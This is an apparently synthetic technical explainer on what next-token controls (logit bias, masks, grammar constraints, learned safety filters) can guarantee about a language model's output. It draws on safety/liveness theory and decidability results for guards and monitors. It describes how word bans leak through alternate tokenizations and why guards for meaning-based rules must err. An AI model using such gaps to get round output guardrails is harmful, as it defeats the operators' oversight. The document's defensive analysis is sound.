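# What next-token controls can and cannot guarantee about a language model's whole output

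## How next-token controls work and what they are asked to do

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or sometimes a single byte. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers who want to restrict a model often intervene at this point. They lower the scores of tokens they don't want, ban words, force the output to follow a grammar, or drop tokens that seem likely to lead to dangerous output. A next-token control is any intervention that acts only by changing the probabilities of the next token.

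Developers mostly want such a control to ensure something about the finished output. A company may want to keep a secret name out of every answer, or to have its assistant write only database queries that don't change the data. But the control acts on one token at a time, and whether it can ensure a result for the whole text depends a great deal on which result the company wants.

### From scores to text

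At any moment the model has the prompt and the prefix, meaning the part of the output it has produced so far. From these it computes one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A formula with the name softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

A sampling procedure then picks one token. It may draw at random according to the probabilities, always take the most likely token (greedy decoding), or draw from only the k most likely ones (top-k sampling). *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) surveys these and many other methods. The chosen token joins the prefix and the computation runs again. Generation stops when the procedure picks a special end-of-sequence token or when the output reaches a length limit, which can cut the text off partway through.

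The probability of a whole output is the product of the next-token probabilities along the way, including the probability of stopping at the end:

P(y₁ y₂ … yₙ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × P(end | y₁ … yₙ)

Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of starting a reply with "Yes", then a 0.5 probability of adding a full stop, and then a 0.9 probability of ending the reply. The complete reply "Yes." has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27.

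The choice at each step is small, but these choices combine into a very large number of possible outputs. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different 20-token sequences. Nobody can list them all and remove the bad ones, so a control has to use rules instead.

Softmax also never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, since exp of any finite number is positive. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that every sequence of tokens therefore has a nonzero probability under such a model. Training and prompting can make a forbidden text very unlikely, but they can't reduce its probability to zero. Top-k sampling does set some probabilities to zero, but it selects tokens by rank, regardless of content, so a forbidden token remains possible if it is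 among the k most likely.

### What a mask does

A mask sets the probability of some next tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they again add up to one. Take a toy vocabulary of five tokens, and an assistant about to begin a database query that may only start with "select" or "show":

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| select | 3 | 20.09 | 0.592 | 0.881 |
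| delete | 2 | 7.39 | 0.218 | 0 |
| show | 1 | 2.72 | 0.080 | 0.119 |
| update | 1 | 2.72 | 0.080 | 0 |
| end of sequence | 0 | 1.00 | 0.029 | 0 |

The two allowed tokens together held about 0.672 of the probability, so the mask divides each one's probability by 0.672. "Select" remains about 7.4 times as likely as "show". In code, the mask adds minus infinity to the logits of the unwanted tokens before softmax, which gives them zero probability because exp of minus infinity is zero. Lowering the logit of "delete" by 5 instead would have left it with a probability of roughly 0.2 percent. *GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026), a system for generating database queries under access rules, therefore makes the minus-infinity mask a precondition of its guarantee.

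The mask in the table also removes the end-of-sequence token, because an empty text is not a complete query. Masking works on whole outputs because of this restriction and the idea of a viable prefix, which is one that the model can still complete into a permitted output. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a small grammar of sums in parentheses. In that grammar, "(1" is viable because "(1)" is a legal expression, but "1)" is not viable because nothing written afterwards can supply the missing opening bracket.

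Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give a short proof that combines two conditions. Suppose the mask at every step keeps only tokens that leave the prefix viable, and allows the end-of-sequence token only when the text so far is itself permitted. Then every output that ends with that token is permitted. The proof does not cover outputs cut off by the length limit. It also assumes that viable prefixes can be identified, which is most of the difficulty.

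### The family of controls

The mildest control is logit bias, a number the developer adds to a token's logit before sampling; OpenAI's interface accepts values from −100 to 100. Banned-word lists go further and are meant to block every way of completing a listed word. A grammar constraint masks any token that would make it impossible for the output to follow a given set of syntax rules, such as those of a programming language. Filters based on a learned risk score use a trained classifier to estimate how likely the finished answer is to be safe, and drop tokens for which that estimate is too low. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such filter.

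All of these controls work from the prompt and the prefix. They can't use the rest of the output, which doesn't exist yet, and they can't take back a token once the model has produced it. They differ in whether they remove options or only make them less likely. *Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prompting, fine-tuning and reweighting probabilities, which at best make a bad continuation unlikely, from masking, which makes it impossible. A better model will make fewer mistakes under either approach, but a masked continuation is impossible with any model.

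### Tokens are not characters

People state their rules about text, but the control acts on tokens, and different token sequences can spell the same text. Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new one, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes. The encoder always splits a given text the same way, but a model generating text doesn't use the encoder and can produce a different split. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has "than" as a single token, but it can also spell the word with "tha" followed by "n".

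The number of such alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text, and "Hello, world" already has hundreds. The product formula therefore gives the probability of one token sequence, while the probability of a text is the sum over all the sequences that spell it. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, find that the standard spelling usually accounts for nearly all of that sum. The other spellings therefore matter little in ordinary use, but they matter more for a control, because blocking the standard spelling can shift probability onto them. OpenAI warns users of logit bias that even at −100, a word can still appear with different capitalization or as a string of other tokens.

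### Properties and three kinds of assurance

A sequence-level property is a condition that is true or false of a complete output. The cleanest way to state one is as a set. Take all the texts the model could produce and mark off the ones the rule permits; an output has the property if it is in the set. (Some properties belong to the distribution over outputs instead, such as a limit on how far a model may drift from a reference model.)

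A control is sound if it lets no forbidden output through, and complete if it blocks no permitted one. A control that blocked everything would be sound, so it is also important to check for over-blocking, the loss of permitted outputs.

When a developer claims that a control "enforces" a property, they may mean, among other things, that a forbidden output has probability zero. Alpay and Senturk prove a guarantee of this kind, and Arjmandi asks for the same when he insists that guarantees be theorems with explicit preconditions rather than things that emerge from a test suite. If the preconditions hold, no prompt can change the result, but the theorem covers only the set of outputs that someone specified. Zhang and colleagues note that exact masking against a grammar ensures that a finished program is grammatical, but not that the program will be finished or do the right thing.

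A weaker claim is that the probability of a forbidden output stays below some number. Einbinder and colleagues propose a filter that would meet such a bound if its predictions were exact. Every prefix it lets through would then have at least a probability c of ending safely, where c is a threshold the developer picks. With c = 0.95, at most one answer in twenty would be unsafe. In practice, a trained classifier makes the predictions, so the bound is only as reliable as the classifier's estimates.

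*Anchored Decoding* (2026) obtains a bound in a different way. It gives each step a budget for how far the next-token distribution may move from that of a model assumed to be safe, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average log ratio between the two sets of probabilities). The budgets add up, so the distribution over whole outputs stays within the total. This limits overall drift but can still allow a particular bad output to become much more likely. For example, if the total budget is 1, in natural-log units, and the safe model produces some forbidden text once in a million tries, the budget alone would allow that text to appear in about 9.5 percent of answers.

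The claim may also be purely empirical, meaning that someone ran the system on a set of prompts and found few or no failures. Testers can gather this evidence for any rule whose violations a judge can recognise afterwards, so it is the most widely usable of the three. But it only holds for prompts like those tested, and a user looking for a failure will try other kinds.

### Four rules for one assistant

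A hypothetical company has an assistant that answers customers' questions, looks things up in a database and can send refunds. Hydari and Iqbal use a similar customer-support agent to show how text becomes action. The model writes tokens, surrounding software parses them into a tool call, the tool's result goes back into the model's context, and the cycle repeats. The company sets four rules.

1. The code name "Bluefin" never appears.
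2. Every database query is read-only.
3. The assistant sends no refund before someone has recorded an approval.
4. No answer conveys dangerous instructions, in whatever words.

Rules 1 and 2 concern strings. For rule 1, the company first has to settle details such as whether "BLUEFIN" or "Blue fin" counts. A simple search of the finished text can then check the rule, regardless of the customer, the question or the state of the database. The control still has to account for the different ways the name can be split into tokens. A seven-letter name can be split in 64 ways, and any split whose pieces are all in the vocabulary spells it.

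Rule 1 could be checked with a search, but rule 2 needs a parser. It applies only to the parts of the output that go to the database, and within them the same word can be harmless or forbidden depending on where it appears. A query that looks for customer notes containing the word "delete" changes nothing, while one with "delete" as its verb removes records. The permitted set is still a set of strings, which the company can define with a grammar of allowed statements.

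Rule 3 is about the order of actions. Refund calls with identical text may be permitted on one occasion and forbidden on another, depending on whether an approval came first. Enforcing the rule therefore means judging a history of actions, which may run over many separate calls to the model and include events the model had no part in. If a manager enters the approval in the company's own system, the control needs access to that entry. If the control only looks for the words "approval recorded" in the conversation, the model could write them itself.

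Rule 4 concerns meaning. The phrase "in whatever words" covers paraphrase, translation and any other way of conveying the same content, so no list of strings captures it, and nobody knows how to write a grammar that does. Whether a response is safe also depends on the prompt. "Yes, the second one" is a harmless reply to most questions but a dangerous one to a few. Einbinder and colleagues therefore define safety as a yes-or-no verdict on the prompt and the complete response together, available only once the response is finished. We can still speak of a set of permitted outputs, but a person or a trained classifier has to judge what belongs in it, and two careful judges may disagree about the same answer.

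## Deciding whether a property can be enforced one token at a time

Before choosing a mechanism to enforce a rule, a developer can ask whether every violation shows while the model is still writing, whether an algorithm can recognise a violation, and whether the model always has a permitted way to continue. It makes sense to ask in that order because an algorithm that reads the output can't find a violation that doesn't appear in it.

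### Violations that show in a prefix

Computer scientists worked on this problem for running programs long before language models. A run is a sequence of steps, much as an output is a sequence of tokens, and a property marks off some sequences as permitted. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, separated two kinds of property. A safety property forbids some "bad thing". Whenever a run breaks it, there is a definite step at which that happens, and nothing afterwards can repair the damage. A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. No unfinished run has broken it yet, because the good thing can always still come. With P as the set of permitted runs:

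- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite prefix with no continuation in P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite prefix has some continuation in P.

"Prefix-checkable" is a less confusing name for "safety" in this sense, which has nothing to do with harm. "The name Bluefin never appears" is prefix-checkable because once the name is in the text, it stays there. "The answer eventually gives the company's phone number" is a liveness property.

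Many practical rules combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S contain every run whose prefixes can all be extended to runs in P. Let L contain every run in P, plus every run outside S. Then the runs in both S and L are exactly the runs in P. S is a safety property by construction. L is a liveness property because every prefix can be extended to a run in L. Either some continuation is in P, and so in L, or none is, in which case every continuation is outside S and so in L. For a text generator, S amounts to the output always being possible to complete in a way that satisfies P, and L to the output reaching a proper end, and a control can achieve one without the other.

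Fifteen years later, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can enforce if all it can do is observe a program's steps and stop the program. He showed that it can enforce only safety properties. The argument combines three observations:

1. The monitor has one run in front of it, so the policy has to judge runs one at a time.
2. The monitor has no information about the future, and the program might halt at any moment. If a prefix would count as a violation on its own, the monitor has to prevent it, even if a later step would have put things right.
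3. If the monitor rejects a run at all, it does so after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, but the converse is false. Schneider's counterexample is the rule that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can't prevent it, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

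*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives the exact conditions under which a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce a property. The property must be a safety property, it must permit the empty run, and an algorithm must be able to decide whether any given finite run satisfies it. The paper also studies monitors that can suppress the program's actions and insert their own. Such a monitor can hold back actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then release them together once the sequence is valid. It can therefore enforce the liveness property "a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit", because it releases nothing until the audit occurs. This method fails for actions that need a response from the outside world. For example, a monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding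 whether to send it.

A mask on a language model falls between these two kinds of monitor. It can in effect insert a token by permitting only that one, and it can keep the model from stopping by blocking the end-of-sequence token, but it can't hold text back or retract it. (A system that hides the whole answer until a checker approves it can do so, but that is no longer a next-token control, and the user has to wait.) Blocking the end-of-sequence token is important in practice because some rules can't be enforced by stopping the model. For example, a stop-only monitor can't enforce "every answer closes with the sentence 'Prices may change'", since stopping early violates the rule. A mask can ensure that no answer ends without the sentence, although the answer may then never end.

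For a rule about the text of a single answer, a developer can count the end-of-sequence token as part of the output and ask whether every violation is definite by the time that token appears. Most such rules pass this test. The rules that fail it concern an open-ended series of actions, events that the output doesn't record, or several outputs at once.

### Rules about many outputs at once

"The output reveals nothing about the secret" is a different kind of rule from "Bluefin never appears", though it looks like a stricter version of it, because nobody can check it by reading the output alone. If the assistant replies "I can't discuss that", whether the reply reveals anything depends on whether the assistant would have replied the same way had the code name been different.

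In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named such rules hyperproperties. A hyperproperty permits or forbids a whole system, defined as the set of all runs it can produce, whereas an ordinary property permits or forbids individual runs. Their main example is noninterference, a rule for systems shared by users with high and low clearance. For every run in which high-clearance users issue commands, the system must also have a run without those commands that looks the same to low-clearance users. By contrast, "no network write after a file read" is an ordinary property, because one run is enough to show a violation.

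Masks work by removing outputs. This never breaks an ordinary property, since the remaining outputs were already permitted, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1, or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on it. If the first two options are removed, the system can only output the secret, although it could have produced each of its remaining outputs before. The original system is also safe only in a narrow sense. If it picks each of the three options equally often, its output matches the secret two times out of three, and an observer who runs it many times will notice which bit appears more often.

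The hypothetical company could run into this with rule 1. If its assistant writes freely about every species of tuna except one, a customer who compares a few answers will learn something from the omission, even though no answer contains the name. Limits on averages raise the same problem. A mask can limit each answer to 300 words, but whether answers average under 300 words depends on all of them. Clarkson and Schneider make the same point about a server's mean response time.

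According to Schneider, monitors that are supposed to prevent leaks enforce some stronger ordinary property that implies there is no leak. The company's simplest option would be to keep the code name out of the model's training data and prompts, so that no output can depend on it. This addresses the rule the company probably cares about, although it isn't a next-token control.

### Whether an algorithm can check the rule

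For a rule that does concern single outputs, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) establishes when a program can enforce it without error. In the paper's model, a generator is a program that turns a prompt and a string of random choices into a finished text. A policy is a set of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that takes a prompt and a text, always halts, and either blocks the text or passes it. An exact guard is both sound and complete. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always halts and correctly determines whether any given text is forbidden.

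Their Theorem 1 assumes that the generator can produce every finite string. It has two parts:

- Every decidable policy has an exact guard, and no undecidable policy has one.
- For an undecidable policy, no guard gets away with a finite number of mistakes. A sound guard will block an infinite number of permitted outputs, and a complete guard will let through an infinite number of forbidden ones.

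One direction of the first part is easy to prove. If an algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids an output, the guard can run that algorithm on each output and block the forbidden ones.

For the other direction, suppose that someone has an exact guard. It yields a decision algorithm as follows:

1. Take any text w. The guard needs a prompt as well as a text, so go through all pairs of prompts and random choices in a fixed order, running the generator on each, until one pair produces w. The search always ends, because the generator can produce every string.
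2. Give the guard w together with the prompt from that pair.
3. Since w is a real output for that prompt and the guard is exact, it blocks w if w is forbidden and passes it otherwise. Either way, the guard's verdict decides the policy for w.

The second part uses the same procedure with an arbitrary guard. The procedure must give the wrong answer on infinitely many texts. If there were only finitely many errors, a programmer could add a list of corrections, and the corrected procedure would decide the policy, which is impossible because the policy is undecidable. A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so it must block infinitely many permitted ones. If the guard is complete, all the errors are forbidden outputs that it passes.

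The theorem matters because not every policy is decidable. Policies about wording mostly are. Amer and colleagues note that one pass through the text is enough to check for banned phrases, or for any set of phrasings that a finite automaton can recognise. But a policy that forbids any program that would ever delete a customer's record is undecidable. For any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M without touching the database and then deletes a customer's record. The new program deletes the record exactly if M halts, so an algorithm that could decide the policy could also decide whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible. A policy against false statements is undecidable too, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem no algorithm can identify all the false sentences of arithmetic. A narrower policy can be decidable. For example, an algorithm can identify all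 the false sentences of arithmetic with addition but no multiplication.

The theorem concerns guards that inspect finished text, but it applies to masks with little change. An exact mask would give an algorithm for deciding the policy. One could feed it a text token by token, trying each way of splitting the text into tokens, and the text is forbidden if the mask blocks every split. Conversely, every decidable policy has at least a crude exact mask. This mask allows all ordinary tokens, checks the text whenever the model might stop, and blocks the end-of-sequence token if the text so far is forbidden. Every answer that ends is then permitted, and every permitted answer remains possible. But under this mask, a model that has written "Bluefin" in its first line can never stop.

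Amer and colleagues also show that adding randomness doesn't help. For an undecidable policy, every randomised guard that always halts is wrong at least half the time on some output. They show too that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can determine from the code of any given guard whether it is sound, though people can still prove this for particular guards. Finally, if no algorithm can list all the permitted texts, there are infinitely many permitted texts that a model with a sound control will never produce, and the same holds for any other generator that produces only permitted text. This applies to a policy that permits only programs that never delete a record, because no algorithm can list all such programs.

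Their Theorem 2 gives a parallel result for monitors that observe a program's actions and can stop it. The policy is a set of forbidden action sequences, and it is a safety property because every continuation of a forbidden sequence is also forbidden. An exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences is decidable. If it isn't, every sound monitor keeps infinitely many permitted sequences from finishing. The proof is similar, because the sequences that a monitor lets finish form a decidable set, and for an exact monitor these are the permitted sequences.

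The two theorems can lead to opposite conclusions about what seems to be the same danger. No guard can tell from the text of every program whether it will delete a record. But a monitor that can observe every action and stop it beforehand can halt exactly those programs that are about to delete one. This advantage disappears when the violation is giving someone a text, because the monitor must then judge the text before delivery, as a guard would.

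Amer and colleagues mention two earlier pieces of related work. Glukhov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem (a general result on the undecidability of program behaviour) to censoring model outputs. Ball and colleagues showed, under cryptographic assumptions, that an efficient filter may not exist even where an exact one does.

### Dead ends

The crude mask above fails because it lets the model reach dead ends, or non-viable prefixes, which no continuation can turn into a permitted output. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for generating programs under semantic rules, illustrates this with the task of writing a sum of odd integers whose total is even. The prefix "1+2" is viable even though 2 is even, because the number isn't finished and "1+221" is a correct answer. Once the model writes "1+2+", the 2 is final and no continuation can make the output correct.

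To avoid dead ends, a control has to test at every step whether the text so far has a permitted continuation, which can be much harder than checking a finished text. Nagy and colleagues point out that this problem can be undecidable even when an algorithm can check every finished text. For example, an artificial rule might permit only texts that consist of a program followed by a row of dots, with at least as many dots as the program takes steps to halt. An algorithm can check a finished text by running the program for as many steps as there are dots and seeing whether it halts. But when the model has written only the program, a permitted continuation exists if and only if the program halts, which no algorithm can determine in general.

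An approximate test may accept some dead ends, so the model sometimes gets stuck, or reject some viable prefixes, which blocks permitted outputs. No test for type safety (the rule that a program never uses, say, text where it needs a number) can avoid both errors, so Nagy and colleagues let their system accept some dead ends. Every program it returns still passes a final check, but it recovers from dead ends by going back and trying another token, which a pure next-token control can't do. For ordinary grammars, Bhat and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that, under stated assumptions about the grammar, their checker avoids both errors and allows exactly the viable prefixes.

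A length limit creates dead ends even for trivial rules. Suppose every answer must end with "Prices may change", this sentence and the end-of-sequence token take 5 tokens together, and the system cuts answers off at 200 tokens. Every prefix would be viable without the limit, because the model could always add the sentence later. With the limit, a prefix that hasn't begun the sentence is viable only up to 195 tokens, at which point the mask has to force the closing sentence one token at a time. If the mask doesn't account for the limit, the model can write past this point, and the answer will be cut off without the sentence. A mask that counts tokens will enforce the rule, though it may interrupt the model halfway through another sentence.

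Kato and Tarashima (2026), in *TruncProof*, measured how much this matters for JSON, a common data format. Their mask permits a token only if some continuation makes the output valid JSON and keeps its total length within the limit. They tested two small, older models on 100 tasks, with a limit only 10 percent above the length of the reference answer. Ordinary grammar masks produced valid JSON in 1 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the tool, the model and the search method, mainly because the models spent tokens on spaces and line breaks. The mask that counted tokens produced valid JSON in 100 percent of cases, but the content wasn't necessarily better. With greedy decoding, one of the models matched the reference answer in 21 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent under the best ordinary mask, even though that mask produced far fewer valid outputs. A slower tree search raised the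 figure to 58 percent.

For more complicated rules, working out the shortest possible ending may be impractical. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, avoids this by always keeping one complete, verified ending in reserve. At each step, the decoder considers the tokens that the model prefers to the next token of the reserve ending. If it finds a verified ending that starts with one of them and fits within the remaining token limit, it takes that token and keeps the rest of the new ending in reserve. Otherwise it takes the next token of the old ending. Because a valid ending is in reserve at the start and after every step, the output always finishes correctly. A poor search for new endings restricts the model's choices but doesn't affect the guarantee.

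Zhang tested this on a model that turns English sentences into graphs of their meaning. With a limit of 68 tokens, a mask that blocked only immediate errors left 74 of 1,132 graphs unfinished, while the decoder with a reserve ending finished them all. He then made the search for new endings unreliable by withholding between a quarter and three quarters of them. A decoder that needed a new ending at every step failed on 29 to 70 percent of inputs, while the decoder with a reserve ending still finished every graph.

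### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility results count outputs, and infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare in use. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed distribution over outputs, some sound guard blocks a permitted output less than, say, one percent of the time. One such guard starts with a finite set of outputs that together make up more than 99 percent of the probability, and passes only the permitted outputs in that set. For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can build such guards for every finite set, so someone has to know which outputs in the set are permitted. The result also assumes a fixed distribution, which a user searching for failures won't follow.

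Real systems also don't meet the assumption that every string is a possible output. Softmax gives every token sequence a nonzero probability, but a length limit makes the set of outputs finite. An exact guard then exists for any policy, even if it is only an enormous table of verdicts. Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take a length limit and produce the right guard for an undecidable policy. Such an algorithm would make the policy decidable, because any text could be checked by building the guard for its length. The proof doesn't settle how much computation a particular guard needs. It might need little, or it might be infeasible because it requires the full table, which nobody could write out even for 20-token outputs.

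Finally, all of these theorems take the policy as given. Schneider's simplest example, a rule that a program sends no messages after reading a file, needs an automaton with only two states. The automaton enforces the intended rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can get a message out, including any obscure ones. Amer and colleagues add that blocking too much isn't necessarily cautious, because it might block a warning that someone needed.

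### The four rules

The company's rules come out quite differently:

| Rule | Does a violation show in a prefix? | Can an algorithm check it? | Does a permitted continuation remain? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Bluefin" never appears | Yes, at its last letter | Yes, with a simple search | Always, since the model can stop | A mask can enforce it exactly |
| 2. Every query is read-only | Yes, by the end of the query | Yes, if a grammar defines "read-only" | Yes, if the mask tracks viability and length | A mask can enforce the grammar exactly |
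| 3. No refund before an approval | Yes, when the refund call goes out | Yes, given a reliable record of approvals | Always, since the assistant can decline to send it | A monitor on the refund action can enforce it exactly |
| 4. No dangerous instructions, in whatever words | Depends on how the company defines it | No known algorithm; some idealised versions are undecidable | Unclear partway through an answer | No exact guarantee; estimate and measure errors |

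Rule 1 is the easiest case because every text without the name is a permitted answer. The model can stop at any point, so neither a length limit nor an approximate test for viability can cause a problem. The remaining work is to cover every spelling of the name and every way of splitting it into tokens.

Whether rule 2 can be enforced one token at a time depends on how the company writes it. A rule that a query must change no data is about behaviour, and for queries that can call arbitrary programs it faces the same obstacle as the policy on deleting records. The company can make the rule decidable by requiring each query to belong to a fixed grammar of permitted statements, but it then has to make sure the grammar is strict enough. For example, some databases let a query that begins with "select" call a stored function that changes data.

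If there is a single refund, the automaton for rule 3 again needs only two states, before and after approval. With several refunds, it has to track which approval belongs to which refund. The approval may be recorded in another system that a mask can't access, so the refund call itself is the natural place for the check. The reverse rule, that every approved refund is issued, would be a liveness property. Schneider discusses a similar case in which a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

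The first question is already hard to answer for rule 4. One could argue that dangerous instructions, once written, can't be taken back, which would make the rule prefix-checkable. But a later sentence can change what earlier ones convey, and if safety is judged on the complete response, it isn't settled until the response ends. Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can check the rule for an idealised reader who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They stress that this isn't a theorem about persuasion, and real readers are nothing like the idealised one. So the theorem doesn't prove that rule 4 is unenforceable, but the company still lacks a definition precise enough to enforce.

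The company could supply one by declaring an answer dangerous whenever a particular classifier flags it. The rule would then be decidable and a control could enforce it exactly, but the guarantee would cover only the classifier's output. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules of this kind instead specify a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

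## Banning words and phrases

The company's first rule, that the code name "Bluefin" must never appear, is the easiest of the four to enforce exactly. Many developers would try logit bias first, but it doesn't enforce the rule, because it works on tokens and the rule bans a sequence of letters.

### The arithmetic of logit bias

In the softmax formula, a logit bias of b multiplies the chosen token's exponential by e^b and leaves the other exponentials alone. The token's odds (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) change by the same factor:

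new odds = old odds × e^b

A token with probability 0.60 has odds of 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5. A bias of −5 multiplies the odds by about 0.0067, which lowers both the odds and the probability to about 0.01. The same bias has much less effect on a nearly certain token, lowering a probability of 0.9999 only to about 0.985.

The 1 percent chance applies to a single step. If the model reaches 100 points where the token has that chance, and the draws are independent, the token appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Lowering the probability at a step from 0.60 to one in a million takes a bias of about −14. At −100, the lowest value that OpenAI accepts, the probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Only a mask makes it exactly zero, but the difference is too small to observe in practice. A bias of −100 therefore works as a ban on a single token, but banning a word is harder.

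AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, was an early product with a word ban of this kind. The game's maker, Latitude, described a small experiment in *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, an article from the first months of GPT-3. The experiment used a question about the capital of France. Without a bias, the model gave the token " Paris" a probability of 41 percent. A bias of −1 halved this to 20 percent, about what the formula predicts, but the model still chose " Paris" because it remained the most likely token. With a bias of −10, the model answered "paris" in lower case, which GPT-3 builds from two other tokens, " par" and "is". When Latitude lowered " par" as well, the answer became "France is a country".

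OpenAI still offers logit bias, but its newer models may not support it. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, states that parameter support varies, particularly among newer reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer). Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, listed logit bias as unsupported on the reasoning models it offered in 2025, such as o3. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom sampling temperature or report token probabilities, but the entry doesn't mention logit bias. OpenAI recommends a different interface, Responses, for all new projects, and a developer in the forum thread *Introducing the Responses API* complained that it lacks logit bias. A company that needs an exact ban will probably want a model whose sampling code it can change, such as one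 with published weights.

### One name, many token sequences

The problem with "paris" affects every word. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between characters, and each gap may or may not be a token boundary, so there are up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to split the string, or 64 for the seven letters of "Bluefin". Each letter can also be upper or lower case, which makes 2⁷ = 128 spellings and 128 × 64 = 8,192 combinations. The first token may or may not begin with a space, which doubles the number to 16,384. The last token can also extend past the end of the name, as "fins" does.

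These are upper limits, since any given vocabulary lacks many of the pieces. But a developer can't ignore a sequence just because the model rarely used it before the ban, as "paris" shows.

### Banning a fixed list of tokens

The simplest design is a list of tokens that the developer chooses in advance and blocks at every step. Latitude built its word ban this way. When a player banned a word, the software searched GPT-3's vocabulary for every token that spelled the whole word, with or without a leading space and in any capitalization, and gave each one a bias of −100. For "suddenly", it found " suddenly", " Suddenly" and "Suddenly", but not the lowercase form without a space, which isn't a single token. For words that take several tokens, the software lowered the probability of the first token, and Latitude admitted that this could also block acceptable but rare words. At the time, OpenAI's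 interface allowed at most 300 biased tokens.

Banning a word by blocking its first token can block many other words too. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic". If a model splits it into "cat" and "atonic", blocking "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token.

Banning one character can also require a long list of tokens, because many tokens may contain it. Sam Paech, in *squash the em-dash* (2025), lists 54 tokens for banning the em dash and similar dashes on one version of GPT-4o. Some of them join the dash to a following word, such as "and" or "which". Even this list omits the single-byte tokens from which a model could, in principle, assemble a dash.

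Lists grow further when the developer wants to cover related forms of a word. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had language models play Taboo in Italian, a party game in which players describe a word without using the handful of forbidden words on its card. Their fixed list blocked any token that began with the stem of a forbidden word, and any token that the stem itself began with. The list averaged 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000. One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria" (an exclamation, roughly "good grief"). Because "per" and "la" are also the Italian words for "for" and "the", the list for that card grew to 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and unrelated words such as "larghezza" ("width").

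A fixed list of banned tokens can guarantee that "Bluefin" never appears, but it will also block harmless text. Most current vocabularies include each letter as its own token, so the model can spell the name one letter at a time. To prevent that in every mix of capitals, the list has to contain at least one of the seven letters, in both upper and lower case. If the developer picks "f", the list also needs every other token that could supply the "f" in "Bluefin", such as "ef", "fi" and "fin". These include longer tokens such as "finance" and "Finally", because "Blue" followed by "finance" contains the name. The assistant then has almost no way to begin a paragraph with "Finally", though it can still write the word after a space, because the space is usually part of the token.

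### Tracking the letters

The over-blocking comes from applying the same ban at every step. The token "fin" is only a problem right after "Blue", so a better control keeps track of how much of the name the model has already written. An automaton with seven states can do this:

1. The state is the number of letters of "bluefin" that the end of the text currently matches, ignoring capitals. It starts at 0.
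2. Before generation begins, a program runs every token in the vocabulary through the automaton from each state, one character at a time. It notes whether the count ever reaches 7 and, if not, what the count is at the end of the token.
3. At each step of generation, the control masks the tokens that would bring the count to 7 from the current state.
4. Once the model has picked a token, the control looks up the new state.

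With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes a table of 350,000 entries, which the program computes once.

| The text ends in | State | Examples of masked tokens | Examples of allowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the tuna" | 0 | only tokens that contain the whole name | "fin", "Finally", "Blue" |
| "Blue" | 4 | "fin", "fins", "finance" | "f", "fish", "berry" |
| "Bluef" | 5 | "in", "into" | "i", "ish" |
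| "Bluefi" | 6 | "n", "nd" | "sh", "re" |

The mask is sound because every way of splitting the name into tokens passes the same seven letters through the automaton. It is complete because it blocks a token only when that token would finish the name. The model never reaches a dead end because it can always stop. A larger automaton can track a list of names in the same way.

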